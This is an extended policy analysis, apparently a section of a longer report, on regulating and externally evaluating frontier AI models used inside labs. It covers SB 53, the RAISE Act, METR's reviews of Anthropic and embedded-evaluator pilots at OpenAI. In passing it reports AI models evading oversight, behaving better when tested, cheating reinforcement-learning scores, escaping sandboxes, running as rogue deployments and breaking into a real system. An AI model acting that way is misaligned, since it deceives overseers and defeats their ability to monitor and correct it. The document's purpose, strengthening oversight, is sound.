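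**The EU AI Act** has no revenue test, and the model is far above its computing threshold. But if the lab's staff all work in California, the Act probably does not apply. If the lab opened an office in Paris and used the model there, it would probably be putting an AI system into service "for own use", which the Act covers. The lab might claim the Act's research exemption. Kwon and Casper think this exemption is meant for systems built purely for science and should not cover work towards a commercial model, though they say key boundaries remain untested. Even a lab within the Act's scope would mostly have to give regulators a general description of its safety processes, because the detailed model report is due only when a model goes on the market.

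**The federal bill** would let the Department of Energy demand the lab's code, training data and weights if its research counted as use "in interstate or foreign commerce". Kwon and Casper think the research arguably would count. The bill also bans deploying a model without complying, but this would give the department no leverage because the lab has no plan to deploy.

So none of the laws in force clearly requires this lab to tell a regulator how it manages catastrophic risk. California could fix this fairly easily by using a test based on spending or funds raised to decide which companies SB 53 covers, though the legislature would have to adopt it. SB 53 already requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, so that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced" companies. On 7 December 2026, a member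 of the state assembly introduced the ASSURE Act, which would extend California's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

### Three gaps that remain for large companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have more than enough revenue to meet the state tests, but Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses that would limit oversight even of companies like these.

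Both states require a large developer to explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, so the scope of the rules is unclear. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. A developer could describe months of daily use as an extended experiment rather than extensive use. Other parts of both laws refer to internal use without that word, which limits the problem. One is the duty to address the risk of a model circumventing oversight, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) linked to growing concern about AI systems evading the controls on them.

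Assessments also go out of date as engineers change an internal model. The EU Code deals with this better than the American laws do. It requires a developer to update its report when a model's abilities change materially, for example because the model has new tools or more computing power. But the developer decides what is material, so a series of small changes might never require an update. The state laws let each company set its own criteria, with the quarterly summary as a backstop.

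Finally, regulators lack information. New York's register will list large developers and their owners, but not the models they run internally. The federal bill would give officials much deeper access, but they would have to know which developers to ask.

Computing power offers a partial way around this, because outsiders can sometimes find out how many chips a lab has. The time needed to reach the American threshold is

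days = 10^26 / (chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × 86,400)

A lab with 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of capacity, would need about 145 days to reach a training threshold of 10^26 operations. With 200,000 chips, it would need about two weeks. A regulator who learned of a large chip purchase could therefore tell whether a lab was able to reach the threshold, but not whether it had used the chips to train one big model or run hundreds of small experiments.

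### What a useful report would contain

The state laws require summaries of internal risk assessments without specifying what they should contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a list of questions in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* The questions apply to any model that does sensitive work inside a lab, such as research, writing training data or testing other models, even if the lab also sells it.

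| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model differs from public ones, its scores on tests of AI research skill, and its share of the computing power spent running models internally | This reveals research strategy, and rivals may speed up if they see a lab shifting resources to internal research | Tell regulators first and publish later, or publish only relative figures |
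| Usage | Its tasks, how long it works without human steering, and how much of its work on training systems an expert reviews | Competitors learn new ways to use AI, and the public may object to weak supervision | Publish a general summary and give trusted outsiders the details |
| Safeguards | The monitors in place, how the lab has tried to defeat them, and the model's results on tests for misalignment | Attackers, or a misaligned model, could use the details to evade the monitors | Publish how the lab trains the model to behave, and share details of monitors through secure channels |
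| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and which behaviours would prompt a response | Staff may avoid looking for problems that they would have to disclose | Let outside reviewers keep their findings confidential |

Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if the lab's use of its models changes significantly. For labs unwilling to answer everything, they prioritise four items: the worrying behaviours the lab watches for and how it would respond, how the internal model's abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards the lab has, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews.

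The replies to the trade-secret objections are fairly convincing, since companies already publish some of this information. Anthropic had revealed, for instance, that it set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview for misalignment before letting staff use it widely. The security objection is harder to dismiss when a report describes monitors, but a regulator can read a confidential description without publishing it. Charnock and colleagues admit that they cannot fully answer the worry about reputation, because an honest report may lead a regulator to conclude that the lab is careless. Regulators need reports partly so that they can identify careless labs.

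The last objection deserves more weight than they give it. A lab that must report every fault it finds can save itself trouble by looking less hard. Keeping the reports confidential reduces the embarrassment but not the risk of a penalty. Requiring labs to disclose how they searched, as the question about defeating safeguards does, would help more.

Anthropic could also have answered truthfully and still missed its largest known error. If asked in January 2026 what safeguards it had, the company would have named its bioweapon filters, believing that they ran everywhere. Only a check of the logs would have shown that they didn't, and logging had been switched off too. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that reports are hard to verify, but think labs have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later expose them. Yet Theranos left plenty of written records, which did not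 deter Holmes or Balwani, and investigators had to compel the company to hand many of them over.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53's whistleblower protection reaches further into a private lab than the rest of the law. It bans retaliation by any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and lets employees who suffer retaliation sue. Once an employee shows that reporting a concern contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

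But the whistleblower protection covers few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility. The law covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and legislators removed contractors from an earlier draft. Most of the roughly 50,000 people with access to Anthropic's unfiltered platforms would have fallen outside it. A lab that assigned nobody to safety might have no covered employees.

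The section protects covered employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who go to a newspaper. They need reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken the law or poses a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe, a standard that is hard to meet for someone who has seen only one team's work. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 imposes so few duties on a lab with no revenue that they would have less to report there. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

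### Investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the date given for its listing in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A listed company in the United States must publish audited accounts and describe the main risks to its business, and its investors can sue over misleading statements. If Anthropic told investors that its internal models were under control while its records showed otherwise, it could face claims from shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

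Securities law protects people who buy shares, so the test is whether a reasonable investor would have considered the information important. A near miss that caused the company no financial loss might not qualify, even if it alarmed safety researchers. Companies also have no general duty to disclose everything important. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* that the main anti-fraud rule covers half-truths but not pure silence. A rating such as "low" risk is even harder to challenge because it is partly an opinion. Investors would usually have to show that the company did not believe the rating or had hidden facts that undercut it.

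The ban on defrauding investors applies to private companies too, which is why the SEC could bring its case over Theranos. But a private lab doesn't have to publish regular reports, so outsiders have far fewer statements to check. SSI's promise that safety "always remains ahead" would probably be too vague to support a fraud case, since courts tend to treat such language as salesmanship. A careful lawyer therefore has some reason to prefer vague safety claims to specific ones.

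Securities law offers whistleblowers a reward, which SB 53 does not. The SEC pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, including cases against private companies. An employee who could show that a lab had lied to investors about a safety test might qualify.

### Requests from Washington

The US government has also intervened without new legislation. For example, it asked for time to assess GPT-5.6. If OpenAI had planned to keep that model for its own researchers, there would have been no launch to postpone, and officials might not have known the model existed.

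The National Security Agency's reported request that OpenAI and Anthropic pause their cryptography research was different because it concerned work inside the companies. It would have made as much sense for a lab with no products. But the agency knew what to ask for because the companies had told it about the weaknesses they had found. The agency also wanted to protect secrets, and a pause would not have shown whether the models were safe.

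Both requests depended on cooperation, and federal policy has moved away from compulsion. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of the most advanced models. WilmerHale reports that leading AI executives met President Trump in September 2026 and endorsed an approach that favours self-regulation.

An earlier federal rule did cover models that nobody planned to release. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies using more than 10^26 operations to train a model to tell the government about the training, who held the model weights and how they were protected, and the results of safety tests. The order had no revenue threshold, so it would have covered the lab in the example. Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

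## Outside evaluators working inside labs

AI labs can invite outsiders in, although neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides for inspectors inside labs. Since 2025, some developers have shown outside researchers evidence that is not public. By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had gone further by agreeing to host *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access to its systems, records and staff.

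Outside evaluators have traditionally tested the model itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes these tests as a way to back up the company's safety claims and guard against blind spots. Testers often got the final version of a model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, gave three reasons why this is too late. First, a misaligned model could do serious damage during internal use, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Second, much of the risk depends on the company around the model, such as whether its monitors cover every system and how staff respond to an alarm. Third, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

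Apollo hoped to be hired for the work it was arguing for, but the summer's events support its argument. No test of a finished product could have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion or found the contractor platforms where Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off.

### What METR read at Anthropic

METR, a Californian non-profit that measures the abilities and risks of AI systems, has reviewed Anthropic's confidential evidence several times. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered a trial report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In that report, Anthropic argued that the models posed a very low risk of *sabotage*, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, including hidden flaws in code and skewed decisions inside a government. It based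 its case mostly on the claims that the models were unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably cover their tracks on them, and probably had no dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

METR read the full document, including the parts Anthropic planned to remove from the public version. It also read a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not reached a danger threshold. It interviewed key employees and gave the company an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm, though it could not publish the answers.

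Some of METR's follow-up questions were about things nobody could learn by using a finished model. METR asked how Anthropic had checked its monitors' accuracy, what the company had done about a "deceptive AI persona" in early snapshots of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on.

METR also judged the redactions, asking how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether anything missing was relevant to METR's own disagreements. The cuts were small, and Anthropic had marked each one. They covered training methods, the filtering of training data, differences between models, and the state of internal research. METR thought the only redactions that mattered to its assessment were the estimates that ruled out a large jump in ability from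 one model to the next. Anthropic described these in general terms in the public version at METR's suggestion.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might do some misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it down where a monitor could read it. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems with Anthropic's report, while the published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic had fixed several of the problems in the meantime. Letting a critic in early improved the report, but readers of the final version could not see how weak the first one had been. In 2026 METR began to publish separate reviews of the original and corrected versions of each report, and it recommended the review of the original.

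| METR's review | What METR worked from | Its verdict on the risk | What the verdict leaned on |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal documents, interviews | Very low | Anthropic's evidence, and the models' limited abilities |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Full report and other materials | Very low but not negligible | Partly on weeks of public use without a major incident |
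| May 2026, automated research by Opus 4.6 | Report and some non-public material | Very low | METR's own tests, and no public sign that the model could automate a whole field |
| October 2026, misalignment | Anthropic's internal report only | Low, as a best guess | Mainly the models' limited abilities |
| November 2026, automated research | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Low, though the models may have crossed an early warning threshold | Mostly evidence that METR could not publish |

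The March and May verdicts pose a problem for anyone who wants to keep a model inside the lab. In March, METR (2026) worried that Opus 4.6 might behave better when it recognised a test, and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. It added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if customers had not already been using the model for weeks. A few weeks without serious trouble are modest evidence about rare disasters. But METR found the customers' experience useful even though it had far more access than any customer, and it would not have had that evidence at Safe Superintelligence (SSI).

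In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development in any field. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted it because of its own tests, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a major field. Some of that evidence existed only because Anthropic had released the model.

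### What the withheld evidence changed

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the unreleased Model 2. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the report's misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

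METR's best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk low. It thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

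The internal version included some examples that were missing from the public one. After reading them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of a redacted document usually have to guess what was removed, and a company's critics and admirers will guess differently. Here the same reviewers could compare what the public saw with what the company knew, so the change in their opinion is a direct measure of what secrecy was hiding, though a rough one based on a few reviewers and a few examples. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding the examples, but the public version still made the monitoring look better than it was. In 2025, by contrast, METR had found almost nothing in the redactions that would have changed a reader's mind.

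The verdict also will not hold for long, because it rests mainly on the model being weak. A stronger successor will need a new argument. An argument based on safeguards would have weakened more slowly as models became more capable.

In November, secrecy kept more from readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on much deeper access. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since a description of how AI speeds up research would help rivals to copy it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they hid. It also warned that much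 of the hidden evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so readers can't assume that another expert would have reached the same view.

The published findings were unflattering to Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been calling for a slower pace. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had the power to redact but let these findings be published. If it had only wanted praise, it would probably have tried to stop them.

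Preparing for an outside reviewer sometimes exposes a problem. In August, Anthropic's staff had to give METR a complete set of records, and while gathering the transcripts they noticed some that their July search for break-ins had missed. These contained a fourth case, from January 2026, of a model getting into a real system, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

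### Four companies, one assessment

A review of one company's report cannot show whether its competitors are any better. In February 2026, METR began a pilot assessment of AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, focused on *rogue deployments*, in which AI agents run inside a company without its permission or control. The companies could ask for redactions, but METR stated that, except where the report notes otherwise, it had not left out any information from the four companies that was important to its conclusions.

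METR wanted to know what the agents could do and whether they would attempt something harmful. In a later summary, METR (2026) listed eight open-ended challenges, ranging from breaking into METR's own computer systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. In another test, MirrorCode, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete versions that would take a person weeks. To judge the agents' behaviour, METR plotted real incidents by how deceptive the agent had been and how far it had knowingly exceeded the user's instructions. One example of overreach was breaking out of a *sandbox*, a sealed environment for running code.

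Using the same scales for all four companies lets a reader see whether a problem is common to the industry or specific to one lab. But the four volunteered, and xAI, SSI and the Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, did not take part. A lab that discloses little and declines to take part gives outsiders no new evidence about itself. The participants' results are a poor guide to such a lab because the participants were willing to be examined.

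The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, so it could not have caught the summer's attack on Hugging Face, however good the access.

### From pledges to pilots

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement in an essay on slowing the development of the most capable AI. Every leading company would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic committed to giving this access without waiting for the other companies.

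Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. By then, details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public, and Altman's main rival had just made one.

On 15 October, Anthropic acted on its pledge and began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team, along with company hardware and workspace (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, although it could have vetoed the review that came out five days later under older terms.

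OpenAI took longer and offered less. In September it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. The principles include giving the company time to fix a problem before the assessors publish it (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They were Apollo; METR; Transluce, a non-profit that investigates AI behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that works on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer.

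| | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and staff | Four months, six people | Six weeks from early December | Two assessments, the second agreed only in outline | Embedded interpretability researchers |
| What they examine | Whether models try to undermine control over themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | The insides of models during training |
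| What they may publish | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limits | One report, on released models only | Covered by OpenAI's rules on publication and disclosure periods | Some findings as the work goes on. The main readers are OpenAI's researchers |
| OpenAI's power over the work | May ask to remove confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Approves the staff, decides on extra access, may ask to remove non-public material | Agrees which run and records METR sees. METR sets priorities within that | Uses the findings to improve its own models |
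| Conflicts of interest | OpenAI's rules on disclosure and cooling-off periods | The same, plus no payment and screening of staff | OpenAI's rules | OpenAI's rules. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company |

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. During this training, a model can learn to cheat the scoring, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July. METR's second assessment would follow an earlier exercise in which METR found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

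OpenAI said the pilots fulfilled commitments it had made under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thought this plausible, but he noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge, and he suspected the company was backing away from it. He still welcomed the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily and the evaluators were credible.

### How much access is enough

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the evaluators had very narrow remits and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the Slack messages in which staff discuss their work. She said conversations matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". Apollo's evaluators may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else at OpenAI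 approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to talk to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Apollo, for instance, will receive unreleased models, snapshots from training, records of suspicious behaviour, and the computing power to run its own tests. That is much more access than a red-teamer gets with the public product. An auditor checking a specific claim may not need to read everyone's messages.

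But the most useful leads are often ones nobody thought to include in the remit. The deleted quality checks at Theranos, for example, came to light because an employee had watched colleagues delete them. An OpenAI employee with a similar story would find it hard to reach Apollo in private, because the contact rule that protects trade secrets from careless talk also lets management see who is talking.

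Apollo may publish what its evaluators learn in conversation only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, a step the company calls *attestation*. Some rule of this kind is reasonable, since an employee may repeat gossip or misremember. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the arrangement as "not comparable" to employee-level access. Transluce's staff will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and will read the models' written reasoning. They can request more access, and will publish what they requested and what OpenAI refused. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

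The most important contract term for unreleased models bars Transluce from publishing results about any model that OpenAI keeps internal, so the public will read only about models that customers can already try. If an internal model were more deceptive than any released one, only a board committee would know, unless OpenAI chose to tell others. Such a rule removes part of the outside scrutiny of a company with products, but at SSI, which has released nothing, evaluators under the same contract could not publish any results.

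The evaluators' best answer to their critics is the right to describe the limits on their work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats OpenAI's agreement to this as essential to the pilot. The right works like the nuclear safety board's duty to list each document that the Energy Department withholds. A refusal becomes public evidence, which gives the host a reason not to refuse and lets readers see which questions the evaluators answered and which they could not ask. But Apollo's right comes from a contract that OpenAI could decline to renew, whereas the board's duty is set by statute. METR also had trouble describing some of Anthropic's redactions, which shows that a secret can be too sensitive even to outline.

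### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on staff who feel free to help them. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack.

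The three published an open letter on 8 October denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They wrote that OpenAI's comments on the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work as they always had. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported that the three accused the company of punishing them for warning about the dangers of AI. OpenAI replied the next day that it had acted after an investigation into a "significant breach of trust", and that the dismissals were unrelated to their raising safety concerns.

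An outsider trying to choose between these accounts would need to know what information changed hands, what the researchers had permission to share, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. The company holds most of those records. Its account is not absurd, since a lab that admits outside evaluators has to be able to enforce limits on what they receive, or it will stop admitting them. But the dismissals could discourage other staff from cooperating even if OpenAI was entirely in the right, because employees who aren't sure how much help is permitted will tend to say less than the rules allow.

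Six weeks later, the pilots came with written rules on whom evaluators may talk to and what they may repeat. Employees on the approved list now have some protection because OpenAI has authorised the conversation in advance, but other employees have a clearer reason than before to keep quiet.

### Can an invited guest be independent?

The writer SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it rents space in a research centre where some lab staff also work. Auditors generally can't have lived with or dated the people whose books they check. Gyges thinks many at METR would have to step aside under that standard.

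The authority objection is the hardest to answer. Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor for an unwelcome report. The objection about social ties is fair too, though METR's published record is evidence against favoritism. It called one Anthropic report inadequate in May and another in October, and in November it published a finding that embarrassed Amodei. The field is also so small that excluding everyone with friends at a leading lab might rule out most of the people able to do the work, at least for now. Recruiting evaluators from cryptography, aviation safety or accounting would help in the longer run.

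Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's study of the Hugging Face attack, proposed a different protection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not only their opinions. Outside scientists would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but could judge their reasoning and notice if a company had picked an overly friendly reviewer. She also thinks it is too early to talk of verification, because companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have investigators produce evidence about open questions. She is right about many claims, but a few, such as the claim that a filter ran on every platform, are already precise enough to check.

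METR's November assessment, which came out six weeks after her essay, shows how hard her standard is to meet. Most of the best evidence was redacted, so readers again had to trust METR's judgement, much as they have to trust the security-cleared reviewers of American warheads.

A company's control over publication does less damage if the public knows about the review in advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab is safe with probability 0.70, and that a reviewer gives a favourable verdict to 90 percent of safe labs and 30 percent of unsafe ones. A favourable verdict from one announced review raises an outsider's estimate of the probability that the lab is safe from 0.70 to about 0.88. That figure would be the same if the company could veto publication, because it would block only unfavourable verdicts, and outsiders would suspect an unfavourable verdict if nothing were published.

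If the lab can commission several reviews in secret and publish the one it likes, the sum changes. With k independent reviews,

P(at least one favourable | unsafe) = 1 − 0.7^k

An unsafe lab that commissions three secret reviews has a 66 percent chance of getting at least one good verdict, and a safe lab almost always gets one. Publishing a favourable review then raises belief that the lab is safe only to 0.78. OpenAI and Anthropic both named their evaluators publicly, which makes it much harder to shop around for a good verdict. A lab that discloses as little as SSI could already have had five reviews without the public knowing.

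### A lab with no customers

Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators in after a summer of public embarrassment, and each had a rival to keep up with. SSI has had no public incident, has no product for customers to refuse, and competes more for researchers and investors than for the public's trust. It would also have more to lose, because its main asset is a set of research ideas known to about 50 people. Six evaluators would increase the number of people inside by more than a tenth, and they might come from an organisation that also works at OpenAI and Anthropic. Long cooling-off periods between assignments would reduce the risk of a leak but also shrink an already small supply of evaluators.

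SSI's suppliers and investors have the most leverage. But Nvidia has no obvious commercial reason to demand a safety assessment in return for its hardware, unless a government or an insurer presses it to.

Competitors might have a better reason to want evaluators inside a secretive lab. Amodei wants every leading company to admit evaluators because none will slow down without evidence that the others are doing the same. A secretive lab outside such an agreement could undermine it. But SSI has far less computing power than its rivals and would benefit considerably if they slowed down, so it might admit a few evaluators in return for their cooperation. This depends on the larger companies agreeing to slow down, and so far they have only made proposals.

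A legislature could require labs to admit outside evaluators. The ASSURE Act introduced in California would place auditors inside major AI companies, though it would cover SSI only if it defines "major" by something other than revenue.

Outside evaluators would cost the lab little. At an assumed $500,000 a year for each person, a team of six would cost $3 million a year, less than 0.04 percent of the roughly $8 billion that SSI has reportedly raised. Computing power for their tests would add to that. But whoever pays the evaluators can also stop paying them. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but it still depends on OpenAI for computing power, devices and workspace. Goodfire's position is weaker. Mowshowitz thought its role looked much like contract work, although Goodfire had reportedly turned down an OpenAI offer of more than $5 billion because it believed it could do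 more good on its own.

Donors can pay instead, as long as they stay interested and have no stake in the labs. Amodei's comparison with banks suggests a more reliable arrangement. The main federal supervisor of American national banks is funded by fees from the banks it examines, and a bank can't withhold its fee because it dislikes the examiner. A similar fee on AI developers could be based on computing power rather than sales, so that a lab with no customers would also pay. The body that collected the fee would also have to choose the evaluators, because a lab that picks its own examiner keeps most of its influence even if the fee is compulsory.

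## Inspection methods that protect secrets

Evaluators who work inside a lab learn its secrets even if a public body chooses and pays them, so a lab whose main asset is its research has good reason to keep them out. Arms inspectors have faced the same problem for decades and have worked out ways to check a single fact about a building or a weapon while learning as little else as possible.

### Managed access to chemical plants

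Factories that can make chemical weapons may also make pesticides or medicines, and their owners have trade secrets to protect. The governments that negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, still wanted inspectors to be able to go anywhere. Under the treaty's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, any member state can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site, declared or undeclared, in another member state. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Neither state involved may vote.

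The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the host at least 12 hours' notice and lets it protect anything unrelated to chemical weapons. The host can clear papers off desks, cover equipment, log off computers, and restrict sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. It can also limit how many buildings the inspectors enter, as long as the inspectors choose which ones.

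In return, the host has to make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that what it has hidden is not part of the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors' report must also assess how much access they got, much as Apollo Research may describe the limits that OpenAI places on its work. The Soviet hosts who closed off parts of a building at Obolensk in 1991 had no duty to offer an alternative, and the biological weapons treaty still doesn't provide for inspections.

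*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the record of an expert workshop, reports that eight countries, including Brazil, India, Britain and the United States, had held trial challenge inspections. The British concluded from theirs that staff can give inspectors some access to even the most sensitive building if they prepare carefully. They also noticed that inspectors grew suspicious of a host who seemed too helpful.

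No state has ever demanded a real challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), from the OPCW, which carries out the treaty's inspections, confirmed this 28 years after the treaty took effect. Governments have asked for improvised missions instead, for example in Syria and Britain. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty but never asked for a challenge inspection there. Tucker says that governments can be held back by, among other things, the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear that the accused state will demand an inspection in return. So the evidence that managed access works comes from rehearsals, in which nobody was hiding a weapon from an adversary.

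Managed access could still help by making a refusal stronger evidence that a lab is unsafe. In an example with invented numbers, an outsider thinks a lab is safe with probability 0.70. If an inspection would expose all of a lab's research, 80 percent of safe labs and 90 percent of unsafe ones would refuse it, and a refusal would lower the outsider's estimate only to 0.67. If managed access cut refusals to 20 percent among safe labs and 80 percent among unsafe ones, a refusal would lower the estimate to 0.37.

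Copying the chemical weapons inspection rules directly would also fail because they would give an AI lab time to destroy evidence. The host can keep inspectors out of a site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, or five days after notice if it gets the minimum 12 hours. A chemical plant can't remove every trace in that time, and inspectors watch the vehicles leaving and can sample the soil and air around the fence. An AI lab could delete its records in minutes without moving anything off the site, so it would have to store them in a form it couldn't alter or delete before anyone asked to see them.

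### A warhead test that hides the warhead

If two countries agree to dismantle warheads, each will want to know that the other is not dismantling fakes. But a measurement good enough to identify a warhead would also reveal its design. One older idea is the *information barrier*, an electronic box that measures the object and shows only a green or red light. But the host fears that the box will store the measurement, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green.

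A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She secretly puts the same large number of marbles into each of two buckets, then empties one bag into each bucket. Bob counts the marbles in both buckets. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but he can't tell what that number was. To stop Alice from starting with unequal buckets, Bob has her prepare ten pairs and chooses nine to inspect before she empties the bags into the tenth.

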